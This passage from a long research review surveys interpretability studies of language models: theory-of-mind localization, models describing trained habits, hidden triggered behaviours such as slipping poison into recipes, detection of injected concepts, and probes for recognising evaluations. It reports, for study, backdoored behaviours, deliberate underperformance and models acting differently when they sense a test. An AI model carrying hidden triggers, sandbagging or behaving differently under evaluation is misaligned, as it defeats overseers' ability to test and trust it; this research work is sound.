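The researchers also tested whether removing the theory-of-mind units harmed only social abilities. On two general language benchmarks, the estimated effect was 0.13 (interval −0.10 to 0.35). They count this as no credible decrease, but the interval includes effects as large as the one on theory of mind. They had also predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than general language. The estimated difference was 0.17 (interval −0.07 to 0.41), which did not confirm the prediction.

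Entity tracking provides the strongest evidence against the view that the theory-of-mind units are purely social. The researchers also tested 13 of the models on a task that lists what is in several boxes and asks for the contents of one, which involves no beliefs, desires or intentions. For most localizers, according to the appendix of *On Emergent Social World Models*, removing the theory-of-mind units hurt performance on this task more than on any other they tested. Analogies suffered less or in a different way, so the damage wasn't equal across all kinds of reasoning. The researchers suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery for entity tracking as well as for social reasoning.

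### A module or a bottleneck

The weights or units damaged in these experiments could be a module, which does work that only reasoning about minds requires, or a bottleneck, which many abilities depend on, including reasoning about minds. Damage to either would lower theory-of-mind scores, but after damage to a module, the model should still be able to copy a passage and say what is in a box.

The language units in AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment are a clear case of a bottleneck. Without them, a model can't understand a question, so it fails every task posed in words, including theory of mind. If the researchers had tested only theory of mind, they could have mistaken these units for a social module. In people, by contrast, some patients with severe damage to their language areas can still reason about other minds.

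Most of the evidence from weights fits the idea that the damage hits a bottleneck, a general mechanism that social reasoning shares with other tasks. The weights Wu and colleagues damaged affect how the model handles position, which nearly every use of attention depends on, and the damage also impaired copying, general exams and stories in which no one is mistaken. The evidence from localized units is more mixed. Damaging them probably does cause a small extra harm to theory of mind, and it harmed analogies less, so these units aren't a bottleneck for everything. They could still be one for keeping track of who or what has which property. That would fit the lookback experiments, where the model matches Bob to his beer using ordering IDs that it also uses for ordinary objects.

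A better control would select a second set of weights or units using a matching task that doesn't require reasoning about minds. In James's story, someone could photograph the keys in the drawer before Linda moves them, and the model would be asked where they are in the photograph. A researcher would select one set using belief stories and another of equal size using photograph stories, then damage each in turn and test the model on new stories of both kinds. If there is a social module, damaging the belief set should ruin answers about James but mostly spare answers about the photograph. If both tasks depend on a shared bottleneck, damaging either set should harm both kinds of answers. The localizers already use photograph stories to select units, but neither localizer study tested the damaged models on photograph questions.

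The two tasks would have to be equally hard for the undamaged model, since a damaged model tends to fail harder questions first. The researcher should also choose the amount of damage using one group of stories and report results on another, which would avoid the problem with κ.

Testing a damaged model on stories that state a belief outright would help to separate inference from lookup. If the text says "Anna believes the cup is blue", the model only has to find the colour again, whereas it has to work out her belief if the text says only what she saw. In Steele and colleagues' experiments, changing whose action the character saw reversed the answer in 99% of cases when the model had to infer the belief, but made almost no difference when the text stated it. If damage ruined answers about inferred beliefs but spared those about stated ones, that would point to the reasoning about what people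 see and know. Equal harm to both would suggest a problem with retrieving the answer.

Sahin's undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), comes close to the photograph test, though it examines attention heads in an intact model. Sahin gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched stories that varied the belief, the true state of the world and the correct answer, and found a group of middle-layer heads that tracks whether an earlier representation still matches the world. These heads affected the answer whether the representation was a person's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer word.

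Sahin concludes that the model may solve classic false-belief problems with a general mechanism for noticing outdated representations. This is fairly direct evidence against a social module for such problems, although it comes from one model. It is weaker evidence about persuasion or bluffing, because a story about a photograph can't serve as a control for them.

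## How does a model represent its own behaviour and character?

The experiments so far have been about what other people believe. Scientist AI, the design from the first section, would also lack knowledge of itself. Language models may have some, but "self-knowledge" covers several abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer trains a model to pick the riskier of two bets. If the model can then say that it likes risk, it is describing its own trained behaviour. If it can say that a researcher has just tampered with its activations, it is noticing an internal state. If it goes on answering as a helpful assistant whatever the user writes, it has a stable character, which needs no self-description at all. (Telling a test from ordinary use is a further ability.)

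Researchers have found that a very small change to the model has a large effect on each of these. This could easily be taken as evidence that self-knowledge is located in one small part of the model.

### Describing a trained habit

In 2025, Betley and collaborators trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. The models often answered correctly. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these set-ups to find out how small a change to a model is enough to produce this self-knowledge. In one, the training examples favour a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. In another, they contain code with security flaws, such as memory leaks in C. The third is a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has to get a person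 to say a target word, such as "ring", without saying it or revealing the aim. After training, the model gets questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

Bozoukov and colleagues used a rank-one LoRA adapter on the second matrix of a single MLP. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

| Change to the model | Risky bets | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
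|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-one adapter did about as well as the full set of adapters, except in the game, and a single steering vector did about as well as the rank-one adapter. A rank-one adapter can only push along one direction, by an amount that depends on the text, so the second result adds only that the amount doesn't have to depend on the text.

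Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, because their adapters had rank 64 and could have used 64 independent directions. They trained Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, including risky and safe choices. They then recorded the vectors that a one-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along a single line. When the training had favoured safe choices, the words closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese word for "reduce".

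Their explanation is that the model had a representation of risk before this training, and that many of its circuits use it. Fine-tuning finds a vector that pushes the activations towards that representation, which makes the model both choose risky bets and answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers.

If that is right, the self-description is less impressive than it sounds, because one push could cause both the choices and the answer without any part of the model tracking those choices. A person who has just heard the word "risk" fifty times might also give it as an answer, without any insight into their own gambling.

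The differences between domains fit this reading. Bozoukov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B separately on risky bets and on insecure code and compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Vectors from one domain produced correct self-descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the model may be adopting a separate "self-aware persona" for each context, but we would also expect this result if one vector represents "risk", the other represents "insecure code", and neither is about the self. The failure to transfer is better evidence than the low similarity, because Wang and colleagues found low similarity even among vectors trained for the same task from five different random starts.

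### Habits behind a trigger, and ordinary habits

A model can also learn a habit that it shows only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose risky bets when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Gemma learned to do this almost perfectly, but it did worse than the untrained model when asked about the hidden behaviour. Betley's team had better results on this task, so the failure isn't universal.

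A constant steering vector was enough to produce the conditional behaviour, even though the vector is the same with and without the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger's tokens already carry information that points towards risk, and that the steering vector changes the queries of the attention heads at the last token so that they attend to the trigger when it is present. Their evidence is that the behaviour disappeared when they restored the heads' original queries at every layer. On this account, the steering vector contains no rule about the trigger, and the behaviour is conditional because of the model's existing attention mechanism.

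Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to make models report their hidden behaviours. They used seven versions of Qwen3-14B with such behaviours, such as switching to French after a trigger or slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes, and one version with none. For each version, they computed a direction from the difference between its activations on its own training examples and on neutral text. They then trained a second adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. On average, for 66% of the questions, at least one of the model's five answers described the target behaviour. But 29% of all answers confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have.

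Since the direction comes from examples of the behaviour, a correct report might reflect those examples more than anything the model had learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by repeating the procedure at five points during the French training. When the model had learned little or none of the behaviour, it described the behaviour for at most 8% of the questions. Once the behaviour was established, this rose above 50%. The adapter therefore depends on something the model has learned, although the adapter may be creating the link between the behaviour and the report.

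All these habits came from deliberate extra training. To test whether models know their ordinary tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often 12 models showed behaviours such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, across nine sets of tests, and had each model predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04 when the model had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it had the exact test questions. The models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behaviour at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it at 0.35.

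Blandfort and Pawar included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which showed no clear advantage in knowing themselves. Asking a model about "you" mainly made its answers more flattering, with lower estimates of harmful behaviour. Models differed a great deal on some of the tests, so there was individual behaviour to know about. A model that training has pushed towards risk may therefore correctly say that it likes risk and still know little about how it usually behaves.

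### Noticing an injected concept

To test whether a model can notice its own internal states, a researcher has to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted a known state into the model. He recorded a Claude model's activations for "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations during a different conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

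An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because injecting a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" even without introspection. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied noticing anything but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

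The most obvious objection is that injections might just make a model say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. But according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Godet found that injections pushed Mistral-22B towards yes about as strongly when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injections. However, Godet also found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

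Morris and Plunkett raise a subtler objection, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention can cause an accurate self-report directly, without the report depending on the state it describes. The push towards risk has the same problem. They regard detecting an injected thought as the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because the concept of bread has no direct connection with the idea that someone has injected a thought.

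*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, detects injected concepts. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37, used transcoders to break the later MLPs' computation into features, and found two groups of these features.

- Evidence carriers, most common in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different ones, and there are hundreds of thousands of them.
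- Gates, in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are active by default, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

The model therefore reports an injection when enough weak evidence has suppressed the gates. When the researchers reset the 200 top-ranked gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the top-ranked evidence carriers had only a modest effect. The MLP in layer 45 mattered more than any other component, but replacing its output with its average from runs without an injection lowered detection only from 39.0% to 24.2%.

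Detection also depends on more than one direction. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected their difference both ways, for example bread minus justice and justice minus bread. If detection depended only on how far the injection pushed the model along one direction, the model could detect at most one of the two, but it detected both in 23.3% of pairs.

Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later layers. When the researchers reset the gates but started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a concept, the model named the concept nearly as often as before. Lindsey found a similar separation between tasks. Models sometimes disown a word that a researcher has inserted into their answer, and this ability was most sensitive to an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts was. These are bottlenecks for particular tasks, and there is no sign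 of a single place for introspection in general.

The ability to detect an injection appears to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported one in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after DPO, a stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The ability is also much easier to bring out than the original success rates suggest. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection at a weaker injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector at layer 29 raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts the vector had not been trained on, with no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised detection by changing only the prompt. They injected concepts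 into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reported them 0.3% of the time. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised that rate to 39.9%.

The model was better at noticing an injection than at identifying the injected concept. With nine concepts, perfect identification would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits without the extra prompting and 1.05 bits with it.

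### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes a broader account of what a model can report. It argues that Claude models have something similar in function to the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, most brain processing happens in separate, unconscious systems, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many systems can read.

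The researchers looked for it with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they estimated how a small change in the residual stream there would change the final layer, at the same token or any later one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They averaged over a thousand varied texts, so J_ℓ reflects what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one sentence. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output step gives one direction per word in the vocabulary. Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The researchers use the term J-space for the set of activations that such small combinations can form.

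For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer the researchers predicted 70% of the time.

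They also divided ordinary concept vectors, like the ones Lindsey injected, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but replacing it had a much larger effect than replacing the remainder. They tested this by asking the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the J-space part with another item's, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. This difference is partly a result of the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The results on hidden reasoning steps are more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that a word the model might say later is also a step it uses now.

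To test what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every token, across a range of layers. Multi-step reasoning fell to near zero in the most severe version, but the model could still classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage almost as well as before. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists simple factual recall among the abilities that survive, but the full results are mixed. Scores held up on MMLU, where the model picks an answer from a list, but scores on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the fact itself, fell below those of a smaller, unmodified model. At least some factual recall therefore depends on the same shared representations as reasoning.

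The 6% to 7% figure doesn't measure the size of a region in the network. There are more word directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so together they can span all of it, and the active ones change from token to token. The researchers say the method captures the workspace only approximately. It misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and it finds little in the first third of the layers, where there may be relevant content it can't detect.

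Claude uses the J-space for reports about itself, descriptions of other people and mental arithmetic, so this workspace isn't specific to the self either. When the researchers suppressed it while Claude described its own experience, the language became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The researchers take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

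### Keeping a character

A model can keep a stable character without being able to describe it. In 2025, a team led by Chen (not the Chen who studied knowledge localization) introduced persona vectors for measuring and changing character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that these are ordinary steering vectors, but that the method can produce one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, even if the trait was an unwanted side effect of fine-tuning. Developers can also monitor how far a model's activations have moved along the vector. Later work extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality, and found that they can be combined by adding and subtracting.

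Lu and collaborators studied how a model represents its character as a whole instead of single traits. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe the assistant axis they found as the main direction that separates a model's default helpful persona from other personas it can play. Limiting how far the activations could move along this axis kept the model from drifting into role-play or harmful behaviour.

This kind of limit, called capping, differs from ordinary steering because it takes effect only when the model crosses the limit. Suppose a model's position on the axis is 5 in a normal conversation and falls to 1 when a user draws it into a role. Capping with a minimum of 3 raises the 1 to 3 and leaves the 5 alone. A steering vector that adds 2 would raise both, to 3 and 7, so it would also change conversations that needed no correction.

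The workspace experiments suggest that a character adds to representations a model already has. The J-space exists before a model is trained as an assistant, but that training changes its contents. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realize the danger. In the trained model, "WARNING" becomes active while the model is still reading the message. Before assistant training, it becomes active only when the model starts to write a reply, and the activity during the message seems to be about the user.

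Character also affects self-reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma no longer reliably detected injected concepts when the researchers presented the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob. It then reported injections that hadn't happened.

### Compact control and compact storage

These results show that very small changes can control broad abilities. They say much less about where the abilities are stored. Imagine a model whose output is

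y = (1 − g) A(x) + g B(x)

where A writes secure code, B writes insecure code, and each depends on millions of weights. Changing the single number g from 0 to 1 switches the model's behaviour completely. But g contains nothing about memory leaks or the C language. If a developer fixes g at 0, the model stops writing insecure code, while everything it knows about how to do so is still in B. In a real model, A and B would also share most of their weights, so deleting B would damage A.

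The adapter that made Qwen write insecure code is a control of this kind. It is far too small to contain the knowledge needed to write a working program with a subtle flaw. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning. Training a single steering vector at one layer, with the rest of the model frozen, recovered a substantial part of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives on six benchmarks. This worked at many layers, and the effects of the early vectors didn't turn into the later vectors as they passed through the network. If being able to control an ability from a layer meant that the ability was stored there, the same ability would have to be stored separately at each of those layers.

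The distinction applies to facts too. ROME changes the Eiffel Tower's location with a rank-one update to one MLP matrix, and Bozoukov and colleagues' risk adapter is the same kind of update. A fact and a self-description are therefore equally compact when measured by the update needed to change the model's answer. This measure leaves out the weights that recognize the tower, those that store the model's associations with Rome, and those that represent risk. ROME also has to add a pairing that the model didn't have, whereas the risk adapter mostly has to select a concept that was already there.

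This means that removing a behaviour from a model can leave the ability behind it intact. The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested almost never reported an injected concept by default. Its middle layers still showed clear signs of detecting the concept, though these faded in the last few layers. Adding a document to the prompt was enough to make the model report it.

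## How does a model represent that it is being tested?

Before releasing a model, developers test how it handles harmful requests and assume it will handle them the same way in ordinary use. This assumption fails if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model can have this ability without acting on it, but even the suspicion that it is acting on it can make a test inconclusive. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model kept remarking that it was being tested.

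Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test itself suggests a test. Many researchers therefore look for the answer in the model's activations.

### Building a probe from pairs

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one has a framing such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they recorded the vector a at the last token of every prompt and averaged the differences:

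v = (1/16) Σ (a_user − a_evaluator)

The researchers then scaled v to length 1. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its vector with v, and a low score means the prompt looks like a test.

Using pairs cancels out the topic. Suppose vectors have only two numbers. A recipe request gives (4, 3) with the user framing and (4, 1) with the evaluator framing, and a tax question gives (1, 2) and (1, 0). Both differences are (0, 2), so v is (0, 1), and the first number, which differs between recipes and taxes, doesn't affect the score.

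Researchers usually report a probe's success as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score for looking like a test than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Suppose a probe scores two test prompts 5 and 2, and two ordinary prompts 3 and 1. The test prompt has the higher score in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as 0.7, because the probe separates the prompts equally well but tends to score the ordinary ones higher.

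### 480 probes in one model

Nguyen and colleagues made a probe from each of six sets of training examples at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, 480 probes in total. They scored the probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which are labelled as typical of testing or of deployment, and kept the best layer for each training set. The six selected probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. The four best were all at layer 23 or 24, less than a third of the way through the model.

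The top probe had been trained partly on SAD, so Nguyen and colleagues preferred the runner-up, which had an AUROC of 0.816 and generalized better to other datasets. Sorting the prompts by length gave an AUROC of 0.584, sorting them by number of special characters gave 0.598, and using random directions at the same layer gave 0.517. The researchers concluded that the probe detects something more meaningful than these surface cues.

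This result is less certain than it sounds. Each of the probe's training pairs repeats a question, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and differs only in whether the answer is the letter for yes or the letter for no, so the framing doesn't vary. A probe trained on plain true-or-false statements, such as whether cells are the complex units of life, reached 0.795, although nothing in its training pairs contrasts a test with ordinary use. The comparison with random directions also favors the probes, because they were the best of 80 layers on the same prompts that supplied the final score, while the random directions were tried at only one layer.

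### Early, middle or late?

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly searched 35 open models for the layer that best separates tests from ordinary use. The highest AUROC was 0.86, at layer 6 of the instruct version of Llama 3.2 1B. The median best layer was 46% of the way through the network, and they conclude that models encode this difference early.

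The best layer varies widely around the median, from the first layer to the last, and is past the midpoint in 15 of the 36 entries for individual models. Qwen3 14B appears twice, and its best layer is layer 33 of 39 with reasoning mode off (AUROC 0.68) but layer 6 with it on (AUROC 0.70). The weights are the same in both modes, so the best layer can't show where they store this ability.

Heidari and colleagues studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested their probes on prompts from an honesty benchmark and from real conversations, and the best layer of every model had an AUROC above 0.7. Only Nemotron 49B peaked in its earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8 there and near-chance results after that. The paper is inconsistent about where the other five models peak. One appendix places the peaks at middle-to-late depth, which would differ from the pattern Nayan and colleagues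 describe, and another places them at early-to-middle depth.

The two studies used different test prompts and read the activations differently. Heidari and colleagues used only the last token, while Nayan and colleagues averaged the score over all tokens. This choice can change the result a lot. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over tokens in Nemotron, the middle layers did separate the two kinds of prompt, but in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3.

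These differences can't be the whole explanation. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same prompts and the same way of reading activations for 11 models, and the best layer still ranged from 2% to 98% of the way through. In Qwen 2.5, it was near the end of the 1.5B and 3B models, near the middle of the 7B model and within the first few layers of the 14B and 32B models. In Gemma 2, it was also late in the two smaller models and earlier in the largest.

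The probe works best at the first of Qwen 2.5 14B's 48 layers. Attention has had little or no chance to combine the words by then, and a score averaged over tokens depends mostly on which words and symbols the prompt contains. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the context more abstractly, making it readable from earlier layers, but a peak this early is better evidence that the probe is detecting style.

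The two studies that averaged over tokens don't always agree either. Both tested their probes on SAD, and in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B they found the highest AUROC at almost the same depth. In Gemma 2 9B, Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4 of 41, while Manek found it 98% of the way through the model. This may be partly because choosing the layer with the highest AUROC misses layers where the probe separates the two classes well but scores them in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC far below 0.5. An average near 0.5 across layers also doesn't show that most layers contain no information, since layers at 0.7 and 0.3 average to 0.5.

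### The style of a test

Test prompts have numbered options, tidy wording and a single right answer, while users write things like "Make for me a google chrome extension". A probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones might detect how the model represents its situation, or only the layout of the text.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate a prompt's purpose from its format by varying the two independently. She took structured test prompts from standard benchmarks and casual ordinary prompts from real users. She made structured prompts with an ordinary purpose by having another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual prompts with a testing purpose. She trained one probe in the usual way, on structured tests and casual requests only, and another on all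 four groups. The table shows how often each probe, at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize the format. Devbunova had matched the prompt lengths in its training data, and the probe didn't misclassify user requests rewritten in a formal academic tone, so it seems to rely on structure rather than length or tone. This also limits what the controls in Nguyen and colleagues' study can show, because a classifier that counts special characters captures only a small part of a benchmark's format.

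The second probe did much better, and Devbunova takes this as a sign that it had learned the underlying purpose. But the probe may simply have learned to recognize where the prompts came from, since all its casual tests came from one dialogue benchmark and one language model rewrote all its structured ordinary prompts. It would then have scored just as well on held-out prompts from the same sources. It isn't obvious what else it could have used, since the opening line of a dialogue contains little evidence of a test.

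Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to check whether the models themselves rely on format. When they asked models to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations, the best AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, the best model reached only 0.622, and the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Their probes did somewhat better on these prompts. In ten Gemma models, probes trained on other data had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, though again only at the best layer for each model.

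They also report that a probe trained on the original SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions, even when rewriting cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. They take this to mean that the rewrites disturb the model's answer but leave its internal representation intact. However, several of the rewrites only add the same fixed passage to every prompt, so the probe could still be using the original differences in topic and wording.

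If the probes are detecting style, that would also explain why the strongest ones don't come from the models that are best at recognizing tests. Manek found the highest AUROC in Llama 3.2 1B, as did Nayan and colleagues. When Manek asked this model to classify the prompts, it gave a usable answer only 60% of the time, and 51% of those answers were right. A model that small can represent the difference between an exam question and a chat message without concluding anything about its own situation.

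If probes detect a general representation of being tested, they should agree with each other and work on new material, but so far they often don't. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified 80% to 100% of the prompts in three of four deception datasets as tests, whereas both of Devbunova's probes classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as ordinary use. The two studies used different models and datasets, but a monitoring tool would have to work across such differences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on four benchmarks to see whether they could predict when a model would produce a particular marker in its output. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661. Directions computed from contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, and one that reached 0.931 on one benchmark did worse than chance on another.

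More convincing evidence would come from prompts that share a source and style, so that only the context shows whether the model is being tested. The context would have to imply this rather than state it, because a probe can succeed on explicit framings by detecting the word "evaluator". The probe's score should also predict how the model behaves.

### What steering changes

Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on purpose in an exam about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. When they then steered the model along the probes' directions, it regained less than 5% of the lost accuracy. They suspect the model doesn't use these representations when it follows such an instruction.

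Nayan and colleagues found a similarly weak effect from steering at one layer. In three models, it changed the AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones by at most 0.017. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once lowered its AUROC by 0.123, while a random direction at the same layers changed it by only 0.009. The three-layer steering also shifted the model's compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, up or down depending on which way they steered.

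The researchers conclude that a causal effect requires intervention at several layers. But they tested single-layer and three-layer steering on different models, so differences between the models could explain some of the difference in results. Steering at three layers also adds up to a larger total change in the residual stream. To show that the number of layers matters, they would have to steer the same model with the same total strength, once at a single layer and once spread over three.

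Heidari and colleagues did get clear effects from a single layer, on a different outcome. They used another language model to rate from 0 to 3 how strongly an answer expressed awareness of being tested. Steering raised the average by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, from near zero, but by only about 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. This shows that steering one layer can be enough to change what a model says about being tested, but not that the model has changed its view of its situation. The steering direction came from sentences about evaluators and users, so adding it could make the model write about evaluators in the same way that an injected vector for bread makes a model write "bread".

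### One ability or several?

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models, including the probe's AUROC, the model's own classification of transcripts and how much a change of framing affected its compliance with harmful requests. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. Models that were better at recognizing test transcripts were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (correlation −0.79), and model size didn't explain this. This ability was barely correlated with the probe's strength (−0.11).

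Some of the missing correlations could be due to noise. Many of the models were close to chance at recognizing tests, and picking the best layer for each probe adds more randomness. Heidari and colleagues looked at individual prompts instead, and found that the correlation between a prompt's probe score and the model's expressed awareness never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, it was no stronger than for random directions. But at least 93.9% of answers in every model expressed no awareness, which leaves little for a probe to predict.

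The behavioural results also make a single "being tested" switch unlikely. Average compliance with harmful requests fell by 4.8 percentage points when Nayan and colleagues told models that a grader would assess the response, and by 5.8 points when they told models that the situation was real. If models simply behaved better during tests, the two statements should have had opposite effects.

Researchers can usually find a layer where a probe separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The stricter definition of representational localization also requires that layer to be reliably better than the others, but the best layer varies too much between studies, and even between two modes of the same model, to meet it. The evidence for causal localization is mixed. Steering at one layer changed what some models said about tests but barely affected how well others recognized them. None of these studies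 changed the weights, so we don't yet know whether a small edit could remove evaluation awareness. If much of what the probes detect is the layout of exam questions, removing that signal could also make the model worse at reading exams.

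## Do facts and reasoning differ when both are measured in the same model?

Researchers have mostly looked for facts with causal tracing and weight edits, and for social and self-related abilities with probes, steering and ablation. They have also used different models. If a fact looks compact in GPT-J and a belief looks spread out in Llama-3-70B, the difference could come from the method, the model or the kind of knowledge. Isolating the effect of the kind of knowledge requires applying one method to both kinds in one model. Several groups have compared facts and reasoning this way, but they have always tested mathematics, logic or simple rules rather than reasoning about people.

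### Why there might be a difference

Facts are largely arbitrary pairings. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Norway, so a model has to learn each capital separately. But one short procedure covers all 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and a model that has learned it can use the same weights for every sum.

Two predictions follow from this argument from shared structure. First, damaging the weights behind one fact should leave most other facts intact, while damaging the weights behind a procedure should affect every problem that needs it. Second, the weights behind a procedure should matter for many texts, and those behind one fact for very few.

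Both predictions are about sharing, not size, since a shared procedure could take up two attention heads or half the network. The argument also exaggerates the contrast between facts and reasoning. Different facts share the early MLPs that add information about a name and the attention heads that retrieve an answer, and a model can guess some facts from the name alone, such as the native language of someone called Kenji Tanaka. Arithmetic might rely on many narrow rules of thumb instead of one procedure.

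### Teaching one model facts and rules

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B five kinds of invented material, with 25 items of each kind. They put LoRA adapters either on all 32 layers or on a quarter of them, near the beginning, middle or end of the network. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly when asked about the items in new wording.

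| Material | Example | Adapters on all layers | Best single region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Daxel" means bird | 99.7% | 97.2% (early) |
| Fact | Norvessa's capital is Lumo | 89.6% | 52.1% (late) |
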